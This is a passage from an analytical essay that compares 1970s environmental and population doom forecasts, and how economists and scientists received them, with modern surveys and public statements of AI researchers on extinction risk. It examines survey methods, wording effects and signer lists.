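There is little evidence for the stronger claim that the academies rejected the forecast. No academy told the public in these 1970s reports that Ehrlich was wrong. The 1986 working group did dismiss the most alarmist views, but it was writing about how population growth affects incomes, and by then the decade in which he had predicted famines was over.

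The academies' silence about famine would also be less surprising if committees never predicted disasters. A panel whose members put the chance of mass famine at 10 percent might write much the same report as one whose members put it at 50. The panels' recommendations are better evidence of what their members believed than the wording of their reports. The 1963 panel wanted to train more graduate students in demography, and the science advisers of 1967 wanted birth control programs whose benefits would come after 1985. People who were confident that hundreds of millions would starve within ten years would hardly have made these their priorities. This is evidence only against near-certainty, since a panel that saw a 10 percent chance of famine could have recommended the same things.

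Critics of the AI warnings therefore have a better example in the New Delhi statement than in *The Population Bomb*. Fifty-eight academies signed it, so nobody can dismiss it as the work of one entomologist, and its warning of "a great risk to humanity" is the same kind of claim as the 2023 statement on AI. But the New Delhi statement is harder to call a failed prediction, because it gave no date or death toll, and some of the environmental damage the academies feared has continued.

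## How economists and other scientists received the resource forecasts

Critics of the AI warnings also cite the resource forecasts of the 1970s, especially *The Limits to Growth*. Most economists who reviewed the book rejected it. Thousands of other scientists signed warnings of environmental disaster in the early 1970s and again in 1992, but few of the best-known signers studied resources or food.

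### What *The Limits to Growth* claimed

The Club of Rome, an informal association of about seventy industrialists, officials and academics, asked a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) how long the world's growth could last. Dennis Meadows led the team, which extended a computer model that MIT professor Jay Forrester had published in 1971. The model simulates five quantities from 1900 to 2100: population, industrial capital, food, nonrenewable resources and pollution. It treats the world as one region and all fuels and minerals as one resource.

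*The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) assumed in its main run that the world would carry on much as before and that its resources in 1970 would last 250 years at that year's rate of use. In the model, however, use rises as industry grows. As the stock shrinks, extracting what remains takes more and more capital, which leaves less to invest elsewhere. Eventually investment can't replace machines as fast as they wear out, so industry shrinks. Farming shrinks too, because it depends on industry for fertilizer and fuel, and the population falls as people die from lack of food and health care. When the team doubled the initial stock of resources, industry grew for longer and pollution caused the collapse instead.

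The book came close to making a conditional doom forecast. The team wrote that, without a major change in the system, growth "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest", and that the most probable result was a sudden and uncontrollable decline in population and industry. That deadline is about 2072, so it is too early to say that the forecast failed. Defenders of the book say it made no predictions, and Spodek, in *Finally, a critic of Limits to Growth*, considers the belief that it did to be its critics' main mistake. The team did write that its graphs were predictions "only in the most limited sense of the word", and compared them to knowing that a ball thrown into the air will come down without knowing where.

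Critics have a weaker case when they cite the book's table of reserves, which lists 9 years of gold, 13 of mercury, 20 of oil and 21 of copper. The team calculated these figures by assuming that use would keep growing at its current rate and that nobody would find more reserves. Known oil reserves would last 31 years at the 1970 rate of use, but only 20 if use grew by 3.9 percent a year. At the same growth rate, five times the known reserves would last 50 years. The team added that actual supplies would depend on much more complicated factors, so the table does not forecast that oil would run out around 1990.

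*Beyond the Limits*, the 1992 sequel to *The Limits to Growth*, is easier to check. *Lethal Model 2* (Nordhaus 1992) reports that food per person in the sequel's main scenario peaks in 1994 and then falls by 40 percent over three decades. Food per person instead rose over that period, which is more than an error of timing, though Donella Meadows and her colleagues had always disclaimed exact dates.

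### What the economists objected to

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won a Nobel prize, published the most detailed early attack in 1973. He criticized Forrester's original model, but his criticisms also applied to its successor. Other economists had less detail to examine because, as Purvis notes in *The Limits to Growth*, the full technical report on the MIT team's model came out two years after the popular book. Purvis thinks the first reviewers relied more on prejudice than on close study. Before the report appeared, several Columbia economists dismissed the book in the *New York Times* as a rediscovery of the maxim "Garbage In, Garbage Out".

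Nordhaus complained that Forrester had used neither economic theory nor data to support a forecast that living standards would peak in 1990. He asked whether anyone could take seriously "Forrester's (or anybody's) predictions" for the next 130 years (quoted in MacroBusiness' *Dr Keen*, 2020). Living standards have risen much higher since 1990, so he was right to doubt this forecast. But his doubt applies to optimistic forecasts too, and the economist Steve Keen argues that Nordhaus's later work on climate change did not meet the standard he had set for Forrester. Forrester and two colleagues replied to Nordhaus in *The debate on World dynamics* (1974), and Ugo Bardi later defended the modelers in a book (2011).

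The economists' main objection was that the model left out continuing technological progress. Nordhaus showed in 1992 how much depends on this. He built a small model in which population grows by 1 percent a year, the amount of land is fixed, and people use up 0.5 percent of the remaining resources each year. Without new technology, more people share the same land and a dwindling stock of resources, so income per person falls. He then let technology improve by a constant percentage each year. His formula gives these results:

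| Technological progress per year | Growth of income per person per year | Income per person after 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.3% | 27% lower |
| 0.25% | 0 | Unchanged |
| 1% | 0.9% | About 2.6 times higher |
| 2% | 2.2% | About 9 times higher |

Progress of only a quarter of 1 percent a year is enough to stop the decline, and rich countries had historically managed 1 to 2 percent. Nordhaus also assumed that people could substitute labor and machinery for scarce land and resources much more easily than the MIT team had, which is partly why even the first row shows a slow decline rather than a collapse.

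Nordhaus wrote that whether growth would continue was ultimately an empirical question, and he did not claim to have proved that it would. He thought critics would go too far if they called the pessimistic scenario impossible. If too much of some pollutant would be catastrophic, and industry could not reduce the amount it emitted per unit of output, there would be a ceiling on output however much other technology improved. In his example, if doubling the concentration of carbon dioxide caused a catastrophe and emissions per unit of output could not fall, the world economy could never grow much beyond its 1992 size.

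A group at the University of Sussex's Science Policy Research Unit had made a similar change to the MIT model itself in *Thinking about the Future* (1973), sold outside Britain as *Models of Doom*. It was the unit's first book, according to *Critical approaches to innovation and alternative policy models for innovation* (2025). When the group added steady technological progress to the parts of the model that lacked it, such as finding resources and controlling pollution, the collapse was postponed indefinitely.

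The MIT team had also tested more abundant resources, but only by enlarging the stock once, which makes little difference when use grows exponentially. In the team's separate model of chromium, doubling the reserves extended the useful supply only from 125 years to 145. At a growth rate of 2.6 percent, annual use doubles every 27 years, so even a huge discovery is soon used up. But if discoveries and better mining expand the usable supply as fast as use grows, the metal never runs out. The Sussex re-runs show that the collapse depended on ruling out this kind of progress, though not that such progress can continue forever.

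The Sussex group included a social psychologist, Marie Jahoda, as well as economists, so its criticism was not just economists defending their methods. Brian Hayes, who writes about computing, considers the group's book the most carefully argued rebuttal. He went through the model's 150 equations for his American Scientist article *Computation and the Human Predicament*, and doing so did not increase his confidence in its predictions.

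Robert Solow, an MIT economist who also later won a Nobel Prize, wrote in 1973 that the model's conclusion was "more nearly an assumption". He thought its most glaring defect was that it had no working price system. When copper becomes scarce, its price rises, which gives manufacturers a reason to use less of it or switch to aluminum, and mining companies a reason to look for more. Solow made an exception for pollution, because a factory that fouls a river usually pays nothing. He thought governments could correct this with rules or taxes.

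Carl Kaysen, the economist who directed the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, made the point about technology in "The Computer That Printed Out W\*O\*L\*F\*" (*Foreign Affairs*, 1972). In Britain, Wilfred Beckerman attacked the book in *Economists, Scientists, and Environmental Catastrophe* (1972), and Nordhaus counts him among its severest critics. According to *The geo-politics of resilience*, Friedrich Hayek criticized the book in his 1974 Nobel lecture because he thought modelers could not know enough to predict what free people would invent. The same article quotes the Pakistani economist Mahbub ul-Haq, who objected that the authors assumed rapid technological progress would stop.

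Nordhaus, one of the main critics, said the forecasts "were not well received by the economics community". He had taken his doctorate at MIT, where Solow taught, so his agreement with Solow is not fully independent. But Hayek and Haq, who had little in common with each other or with Solow, also rejected the book.

The best-known exception was Jan Tinbergen, who shared the first Nobel prize in economics. In *Debate sobre el crecimiento*, an interviewer asked Nordhaus why American economists were harshly criticizing the MIT team's book when Tinbergen was not. Nordhaus answered that the team had made a real contribution by putting into numbers what people had understood only vaguely. In a 1977 article, Tinbergen cited an estimate that the world could produce thirty times as much food as in 1970, and asked ecologists how much too high it was. He took the ecological threats seriously, but he was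 not predicting collapse by asking this.

Geologists also had expertise on whether minerals would run out, since they know more than economists about what is in the ground. The MIT team quoted one geologist, Thomas Lovering, who doubted that cheap energy would make it practical to extract metals from ordinary rock. He was more pessimistic than most of the economists quoted here, but he was addressing only one proposed remedy, so his view does not amount to support for the team's forecast.

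Some specialists in resource economics took a middle position. Lincoln Gordon of Resources for the Future, a resource economics research institute, wrote in Resources in 1976 that the team had used "fictitious data and dubious methodology". He also thought the optimists went too far. He accepted that growth must have some ultimate limit, but thought no one could prove it was near.

### Who signed the environmental warnings

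In May 1971, six scientists gave the United Nations Secretary-General, U Thant, a message signed by 2,200 scientists from 23 countries about an "unprecedented common danger". The peace group Dai Dong had drafted the message, known as the *Menton statement* (1971), at a meeting in Menton, France. The statement blamed pollution, the depletion of resources, population growth and war. It said that vast increases in suffering were probable in the immediate future, and raised the possibility of "the extinction, or virtual extinction, of human life on Earth".

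The Menton message described extinction as a risk, which makes it the closest counterpart from the period to the 2023 AI statement. Its signers said even less about the size of the risk than the AI signers, who ranked the risk from AI with nuclear war. Critics of the AI warnings can fairly cite the message as a case of many scientists warning of human extinction. They can't call its extinction warning a failed prediction, although its claim that vast suffering was probable has fared badly.

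Dai Dong collected signatures for the message mainly from biologists and environmental scientists, and four of the signers had Nobel prizes. A biologist who studies how pollutants damage living things has expertise on part of the message's subject, but that expertise doesn't cover copper reserves, grain harvests or the causes of war.

*A Blueprint for Survival* filled the January 1972 issue of *The Ecologist*, a British magazine, and more than thirty scientists and other academics signed it. Edward Goldsmith and Robert Allen, both on the magazine's staff, wrote most of it. The *Blueprint* said that if current trends continued, society would break down and the planet's life-support systems would suffer irreversible damage, possibly by 2000 and "certainly within the lifetimes of our children". This conditional doom forecast is stronger than anything in the Menton message.

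The best-known signers were the biologist Julian Huxley, the ecologist Frank Fraser Darling, the immunologist Peter Medawar, the ornithologist Peter Scott and the economist E. J. Mishan, a critic of economic growth. None of the five specialized in minerals or food production. The signers endorsed the document's basic principles but not every detail, so a signature doesn't prove that someone accepted the date.

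The *Blueprint* drew partly on *The Limits to Growth*. A colleague quoted in Green History recalled that Goldsmith had a draft of the MIT book long before publication. Allen insisted that it was only one of many sources and by no means the most important. Even so, the two documents should not count as independent investigations that reached the same result.

The third warning came twenty years later from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group. Its main author was Henry Kendall, a particle physicist with a Nobel prize. The warning, printed in Peace Magazine as *World scientists' warning to humanity*, begins with the claim that "human beings and the natural world are on a collision course". The signers warned that current practices "may so alter the living world" that it could no longer sustain life as people knew it, and that only one or a few decades remained to avert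 the threats. They were mostly describing a risk, and they gave a deadline for action rather than a date for the catastrophe.

The first version of the Union of Concerned Scientists' *1992 World Scientists' Warning to Humanity* (1992) had 1,575 signatures, including those of 101 Nobel laureates. The group says the total later rose to some 1,700, including a majority of the living laureates in the sciences. It had sought signers among members of leading academies on five continents, and in 1994 it said the response showed that "a broad consensus is emerging", but counting only the people who agreed to sign can't measure a consensus. The group has since called parts of the document "deeply problematic" because the document concentrated on population and said little about consumption by the rich.

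Nobody seems to have counted how many signers of these three warnings were specialists in resources or food. The organizers of the 1992 warning selected signers for eminence, and the science Nobels go to physicists, chemists and medical researchers. The lists probably include some agronomists and geologists, but the publicity relied on the number of signers and their prizes. A list of people who signed an AI warning likewise doesn't show how many specialists support it if the signers' fields are unknown.

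The signers may still have been right about the environment. *Lethal Model 2* contrasts the MIT book with the *Study of Critical Environmental Problems* (1970), in which scientists identified climate change as a potentially serious global issue and asked for only a modest change in priorities. Nordhaus also warned economists that past false alarms do "not mean that the woods are safe". He thought technology and markets could deal with scarce minerals, but that governments might lack the will to control pollution.

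### The bet between Ehrlich and Simon

Biologists and economists tended to disagree about scarcity partly because they differed over substitution, such as using aluminum when copper runs short. According to a newsletter from the Federation of American Scientists, biologists writing about lost species and materials disregarded substitution, while economists emphasized it. Biologists therefore feared for humanity's life-support system, while economists expected annual growth to fall by a percentage point or two at worst.

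Ehrlich and Julian Simon bet on this disagreement in 1980. Simon challenged Ehrlich in an economic and social science journal to name any raw materials, and Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, staking $200 on each. Simon would pay the difference if the metals cost more in September 1990, after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich would pay it if they cost less.

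All five metals in the bet became cheaper. Tin and tungsten fell by more than 60 percent and copper by about 20 percent, while nickel and chromium fell only slightly, according to Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025), which uses annual average prices. Ehrlich mailed Simon a check for $576.07 but was unmoved. According to Donella Meadows, who co-wrote *The Limits to Growth*, he compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says things are going well as he passes the tenth floor.

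Simon was partly lucky to win the bet. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski calculated in *Luck or skill?* (2010) who would have won it in every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6 percent of the 99 bets, with an average return of 12.8 percent, and the 1980s were among his 15 worst periods.

This doesn't mean metals were becoming scarcer. The 99 periods overlap heavily, and the data cover only about ten separate decades, so 61.6 percent is roughly six wins out of ten. Ehrlich's average return is also misleading, because a price can rise by more than 100 percent but can't fall by more than 100 percent. If a price doubles in one decade and halves in the next, the two bets return 100 percent and minus 50 percent, an average gain of 25 percent, even though the metal ends at its starting price.

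The bet was therefore a weak test. Suppose Simon had an even chance of winning if prices had no long-run trend, and a one-in-five chance if Ehrlich was right that they were rising. Someone who began undecided between the two views should then have been about 71 percent confident in Simon's after he won. The longer record is better evidence for Simon's view. The world now mines about 40 times as much copper and 250 times as much nickel each year as in 1900, yet the real prices of the five metals have changed little overall.

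Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider later proposed a second bet, on trends between 1994 and 2004, but Simon declined. Three scholars who checked the results, quoted in Bet On It's *Truth Serum*, concluded that Ehrlich and Schneider would have won under the terms they proposed. One proposed measure was fertile cropland per person, which was almost certain to fall as the population grew, even if people ate better.

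## What surveys of AI researchers find about extinction risk

Nobody seems to have asked the agricultural economists of 1970 how likely mass famine was, but AI researchers have answered similar questions about AI several times since 2016. In the largest survey to ask for a probability, the median answer was a 5 percent chance that AI causes human extinction or something about as bad, and the median was 10 percent under one wording of the question. When researchers in another large survey were asked what worried them most about AI, only about 3 percent named existential risk, the danger that AI will wipe out humanity or do it irreversible harm. The two results can both be true because the questions were different.

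### How AI Impacts ran its survey

The 5 percent figure comes from the 2023 round of ESPAI. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, also ran the survey in 2016, 2022 and 2024. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed people who had published in the past year at any of six leading AI research venues (the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR). According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the group wrote to everyone whose contact details it could find, about 20,000 researchers. It heard back from 2,778 and puts the response rate at 15 percent. It offered $50 for taking part and sent many reminders. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, because a letter about extinction might have drawn mostly people who already worried about it.

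The survey had more questions than one person would answer in the 15 minutes it took, so AI Impacts gave most of them to a randomly chosen 5 to 50 percent of respondents. Because each group was random, its answers are a fair estimate of what all the respondents would have said. Random groups can also be used to test the effect of wording. If two groups of several hundred people see different wordings and give clearly different answers, the wording is almost certainly the reason.

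The main question on extinction had three versions, and each respondent saw one of them:

- The general version asked how likely it is that AI will one day bring about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent.
- The hundred-year version asked for the probability of the same thing within the next 100 years. The median was again 5 percent.
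- The loss-of-control version asked for the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause that outcome. The median was 10 percent.

About 95 percent of respondents answered the version of the question they received. Only about a quarter saw the hundred-year version, and some readers wrongly concluded that most of the sample had refused to answer.

All respondents also got a separate question about how good or bad the long-run result would be for humanity, assuming that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome, with human extinction as the example, was also 5 percent.

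### What the answers mean

The mean answer to the hundred-year version was 14.4 percent, almost three times the median. A few very high answers can raise the mean a lot, but the median is the middle answer when all the answers are in order, so it doesn't depend on how extreme the highest ones are. For example, if ten researchers answered 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 30 and 70 percent, the median would be 5 percent and the mean 14.4 percent, with almost half of the mean coming from the 70. If the highest answer were 100 instead, the mean would rise to 17.4 percent and the median would still be 5.

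"Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI" found that between 38 and 51 percent of the researchers surveyed, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

The median better shows what an ordinary researcher thinks. The mean is better for an outsider who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right, because the outsider's own probability should be the average of theirs. But this gives someone who typed a number without much thought the same weight as someone who has studied the problem for years.

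A median of 5 percent supports warnings that AI could cause extinction but counts against predictions that it will. Sixty-eight percent of respondents thought good outcomes from machines that outperform people were more likely than bad ones. Yet 48 percent of these optimists, or about a third of all respondents, gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome.

The respondents gave these answers in October 2023, and AI has advanced a great deal since then. AI Impacts has also published the results of the next round, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose subtitle describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The 2023 round is still the largest, with almost 1,200 more respondents than the 2024 one.

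In 2022, researchers' combined forecast gave machines an even chance of being able to outperform people at every task by 2060. A year later, that date had moved up to 2047. Their median estimates of the chance of extinction stayed the same, at 5 or 10 percent depending on the question. The one comparable question in 2016 also had a median of 5 percent.

That stability shows that the public warnings of 2023 did not create the concern, which existed seven years earlier. It is also a little suspicious, because researchers who learn that powerful AI may come 13 years sooner have reason to think there is less time to make it safe, and one would expect at least some of them to raise their estimates. Perhaps others lowered theirs for good reasons. But 5 percent may also be something of a stock reply that people give when they think an event is unlikely but don't want to rule it out.

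### Objections to the questions

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading its questions. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". In particular, some required respondents to assume that someone will eventually build a machine able to outperform people at everything, which not every AI researcher accepts. He said almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion.

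He is right that the separate question on long-run outcomes assumes such machines will exist, so a person who doubts this can't express the doubt in the answer. But the three versions of the main extinction question don't make that assumption, and their medians were 5, 5 and 10 percent, so the assumption can't have produced the 5 percent.

Dietterich's broader complaint, that asking about extinction makes it seem like a real possibility, is harder to answer. AI Impacts points out that half of the respondents had to consider everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before any question mentioned extinction. If the order matters, that half should have given lower estimates, so comparing the two halves would test the complaint directly.

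Some critics also distrust the survey because of its funding. AI Impacts has received money from organizations that promote effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has increasingly treated AI as a threat to human survival. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, responded in Scientific American that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against AI driving humanity extinct. AI Impacts adds that much of the money raised for the survey went to paying respondents so that more of them would answer. A funder's views could only have distorted the results through the wording of the questions or through who took part, and both can be checked without guessing at anyone's motives.

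Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He objected that the survey invited "baseless speculation about human extinction without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen. The loss-of-control version does name a mechanism, though a vague one, and its median was twice that of the general version. The two medians are inconsistent, because extinction through loss of control of AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI and can't be more probable than the whole category. No individual contradicted themselves, because different people answered the two versions. But naming a cause apparently made the outcome easier to imagine, so the more specific question van Erven wanted might well have produced higher estimates.

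Wording had even larger effects elsewhere in the 2023 survey:

| Subject of the question | Answer to one wording | Answer to another |
|---|---|---|
| Median chance of extinction or similar disempowerment | From AI advances in general: 5% | From loss of control over AI: 10% |
| Year by which there is an even chance that machines can outperform people at all work | At every task: 2047 | In every occupation: 2116 |
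| Years until there is an even chance that machines can outperform people at every task | When respondents chose years to fit given probabilities: 17 | When they chose probabilities to fit given years: 34 |

The 69-year gap between the answers about tasks and those about occupations is the strongest reason not to treat the answers as forecasts. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap. They note that only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and that people asked about occupations had first considered several particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon. If such differences can shift answers about dates by decades, the difference between 5 and 10 percent doesn't mean much.

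An experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament of AI experts and superforecasters, raises a more serious doubt about the survey. Karger and colleagues gave one group of people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for the chance of extinction in the form "1 in X". As AI Impacts acknowledges, this lowered the estimates by a factor of almost a million. A reduction of that size would turn 5 percent into about 1 in 20 million. If AI researchers reacted the same way, the survey would no longer be evidence that they take the risk seriously.

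AI Impacts thinks this is unlikely. A respondent who means one in a million but feels obliged to type a whole number would type 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also answered 10 percent or more, and it would be strange if all of them had meant a tiny probability. As far as AI Impacts knows, only one experiment has found the effect. The respondents who had thought most about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave similar or slightly higher probabilities than the rest, though one might expect careful thought to lower the numbers if they were a mistake.

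The first of these replies rules out the idea that people were rounding up, but it doesn't address the possibility that many respondents have no definite number in mind and choose one that sounds small on whatever scale they are using. Five sounds small on a scale of 0 to 100, and one in a million sounds small to someone who has just read about lightning. If so, neither number reflects a settled belief, and the lightning example may have pulled estimates down just as the percentage scale pulls them up. The experiment changed both the examples and the format at once, so it can't show which of them mattered.

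There is some reason to trust the tiny estimates less. The superforecasters in the institute's tournament were used to working with small probabilities, yet their median estimate was 0.38 percent. That is about 13 times lower than 5 percent, but tens of thousands of times higher than 1 in 20 million.

### Extinction and disempowerment in one category

The 2023 survey question covered both human extinction and "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment," but headlines reported that researchers saw a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity. A respondent could answer 5 percent while thinking mainly of a future in which people survive but machines make every important decision, permanently and against people's wishes.

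AI Impacts chose the broad category because it was interested in anything that would effectively end humanity, whether or not everyone died. It lists the resulting ambiguity among the survey's main limitations and acknowledges that literal extinction may account for only a small part of the probability. Some respondents commented on other dangers, and AI researchers often seem more concerned about those than about extinction.

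This matters for the comparison with the 1970s because Ehrlich predicted deaths and the Center for AI Safety's statement warned of extinction. A researcher's probability of extinction alone can't be higher than their ESPAI answer, but it could be much lower. The median respondent saw a 5 percent chance of a permanent catastrophe for humanity, possibly extinction.

### Who did not answer

About 85 percent of the researchers AI Impacts wrote to never answered, so the results could have a large non-response bias, the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ in opinion from those who do not. Dietterich declined to take part because he disliked the questions. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she doesn't usually reply to strangers who email asking her to do more work. She suspects such surveys attract junior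 people and people keen to be heard. She also objects that AI Impacts left out the main AI ethics conferences, whose authors might have had different priorities.

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 95 percent of those who answered at least one question reached the final page. Even if the 5 percent who dropped out had been the least worried people in the sample, and the least worried 5 percent of the rest had skipped the main extinction question, the median answer with everyone included would still have been 5 percent.

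Worried activists did not produce the survey's 5 percent median. The best evidence comes from respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5 percent, and people who have barely thought about a danger are unlikely to fill in a survey to warn the world about it. Only about 10 percent of respondents described the subject as a particular interest.

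This doesn't rule out the opposite bias, in which people who consider the subject silly don't take part. AI Impacts knows of a few who stayed away for that reason. In 2024 it gave people who declined the survey a link to explain why, and 2 of the 12 who used it said they wanted to prevent harm they expected from such research. Twelve people out of tens of thousands are too few to support any estimate.

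Nonresponse bias would have to be very strong to remove the result altogether. If 40 percent of respondents put the risk at 10 percent or more, and nonrespondents were only half as likely to rate it that high, the share among all 20,000 researchers would still be 23 percent. The differences AI Impacts could measure were smaller than this and partly cancel out. Women responded at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who took their first degree in Asia also responded less often, and they gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment than others did.

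The finding about people who had hardly thought about the subject makes bias a less likely explanation of the 5 percent, but it also means that respondents could reach the typical answer without studying the question. Dietterich doubts that most people who answer these surveys are "performing a careful risk analysis", and AI Impacts doesn't claim that they are. Grace defends the survey on the more modest grounds that it disproves something people used to say, that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. If true, that would have been a strong reason for the public to relax.

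### What researchers worry about most

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by a team at University College London. The team thought that asking for probabilities hides how varied and uncertain researchers' opinions are, so it included an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" In June and July 2024 it invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on a public preprint server since 2020 to take part. It received 3,718 written answers to this question and sorted them by hand into 51 categories, placing some answers in two or three.

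About 126 respondents (3.4 percent) named existential risk as a concern. Larger shares named malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent), lost jobs (7.1 percent) and exaggerated claims about AI (5.1 percent).

The 3.4 percent leaves out some answers that ESPAI's question would have covered. The team counted worries about alignment and control, meaning whether AI will follow human values and instructions, as a separate category with 4.0 percent of answers, and disempowerment as another with 1.0 percent. Since one answer could fall into several categories, the combined share is between 4.0 and 8.4 percent. Even the upper limit, which is more than twice the original 3.4 percent, is a small minority.

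A median probability of 5 percent is compatible with a share this small, because people can think a disaster is possible without worrying about it most. Most homeowners would probably name the roof or the mortgage as their main worry, and few would name fire, though nearly all of them buy fire insurance. Misinformation and misuse are already happening, while the typical respondent thinks extinction is 95 percent likely never to happen.

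ESPAI's respondents fit this description. More than half thought that AI's effects on misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality deserved substantial or extreme concern, and the median respondent put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 5 percent. Bao and colleagues surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and, according to a summary by O'Donovan's team, classified 41 percent as seeing both high risks and high benefits. In the University College London survey, 87 percent thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. That does not show that they rejected the extinction warning, because 68 percent of ESPAI's respondents were also optimists, despite that survey's 5 percent median.

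The two results are somewhat in tension. If a 5 percent chance of disaster meant a 5 percent chance that all 8 billion people die, the expected loss would be 400 million lives. Someone who believed this and acted on it would probably not name hype as their main worry about AI. Few people worry in proportion to expected deaths, though, and many who consider nuclear war possible seldom think about it. Even so, the open answers suggest that many researchers who would answer 5 percent don't believe it very strongly, which fits the suspicion that the figure is partly a stock reply.

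O'Donovan and colleagues go further and conclude that researchers tend to regard AI as a "normal technology", Narayanan and Kapoor's phrase, rather than as a potential superintelligence. A question about respondents' main worry can't establish that. Their survey also contains evidence against it, because 51 percent of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable and only 24 percent disagreed. AGI usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work, though the team didn't define the term. Even among those who thought AGI inevitable, only 5 percent named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 percent of those who didn't.

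AI Impacts considers the London survey much weaker than its own and puts its response rate at 4 percent, while O'Donovan's team reports 7.6 percent. The higher figure counts all 7,595 people who started the survey, and the lower one counts only the 4,260 responses the team analyzed after excluding unfinished ones and those without recorded consent. The 7.6 percent figure is fairer to compare with ESPAI's 15 percent, which also includes people who didn't finish. The London team didn't pay its respondents, which probably made it harder to attract people without strong opinions. Its sample was also broader, including researchers from other sciences who apply AI tools and social scientists who study AI's effects. ESPAI's narrower sample is therefore better for learning what specialists think, though publishing at a leading AI conference doesn't make someone a specialist on extinction.

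Each group asked about what it considered important. AI Impacts wanted numbers for the gravest risks. O'Donovan's team started from the view that a few powerful voices dominate the public debate, and it describes existential risks as speculative. Asking the same people both questions would have been more informative, because it would have shown how many of those who answered 10 percent or more also named extinction as their main worry.

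### Scaling, speed and slowing down

A 2025 survey of 475 AAAI members adds only a little evidence about extinction risk. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 76 percent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches, such as by adding data and computing power, would produce AGI. That bears on how soon dangerous systems might arrive, but members who doubted current approaches could still fear AGI built by a new method. The members also answered before most of the advances of 2025 and 2026. In the same survey, 77 percent put an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of the direct pursuit of AGI. They favored caution, but the result doesn't show which risks they had in mind.

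The policies researchers favor may also indicate how seriously they take the danger. In the 2024 London survey, O'Donovan and colleagues found that respondents who thought AGI inevitable were much more likely than others to want AI developed as quickly as possible, even though they were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry. Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems.

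The headline share alone isn't enough to give that result the same weight as ESPAI's. A majority would be important news if it came from several thousand randomly invited conference authors, but no surprise if it came from people who had chosen to join a discussion of AI safety. The wording matters as much, because "slowing" could mean anything from a few more months of testing to an international ban, and combining it with "stopping" hides how many respondents wanted each. Researchers could also want to slow down because they worry mainly about misuse, misinformation or jobs rather than extinction. Most of the London respondents didn't worry mainly about those issues, but many more did than worried about extinction.

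## Who has signed or issued warnings about AI extinction

Signing a statement or issuing a public warning shows what a person will say under their own name, which can be much riskier for a laboratory employee than answering a survey.

Leading AI researchers have signed three widely publicized statements since 2023, but only the 2023 statement mentions extinction in the text they signed. In September 2026, some researchers went further by giving probabilities in their individual warnings.

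### The 2023 statement

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, signed in May 2023, says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The organizers explain that they kept it short because they thought people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and they wanted to make public how many experts shared that concern. The statement leaves out dates and mechanisms, which would have given some people a reason not to sign.

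Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported more than 350 signers on the first day and described them as executives, researchers and engineers working in AI. The Center for AI Safety also counted philosophers, economists and climate scientists among them. It labels each prominent signer either an AI scientist or an "other notable figure". Of the first fifty names on the list, 28 are labeled AI scientists. The other 22 include Bill Gates and a member of Congress, but also Sam Altman and Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief executive and chief technology officer. The labels are imperfect, but they make this list more informative than the scientists' warning of 1992, because nobody seems to have counted that warning's signers by field.

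The list includes some of the field's most eminent scientists, among them Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, and David Silver, who helped create the Go-playing program AlphaGo. The center checked each signature by email or in person. It also advertised three Turing Award winners, though one, Martin Hellman, won for cryptography. Meta's leaders did not sign, and The Decoder noted that LeCun, then the company's chief AI scientist, was also missing.

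Even if all 350 signatories had been AI researchers, they would have been less than 2 percent of the roughly 20,000 researchers AI Impacts invited to take its survey later that year. This does not show that the rest disagreed, because nobody knows how many of them had the chance to sign.

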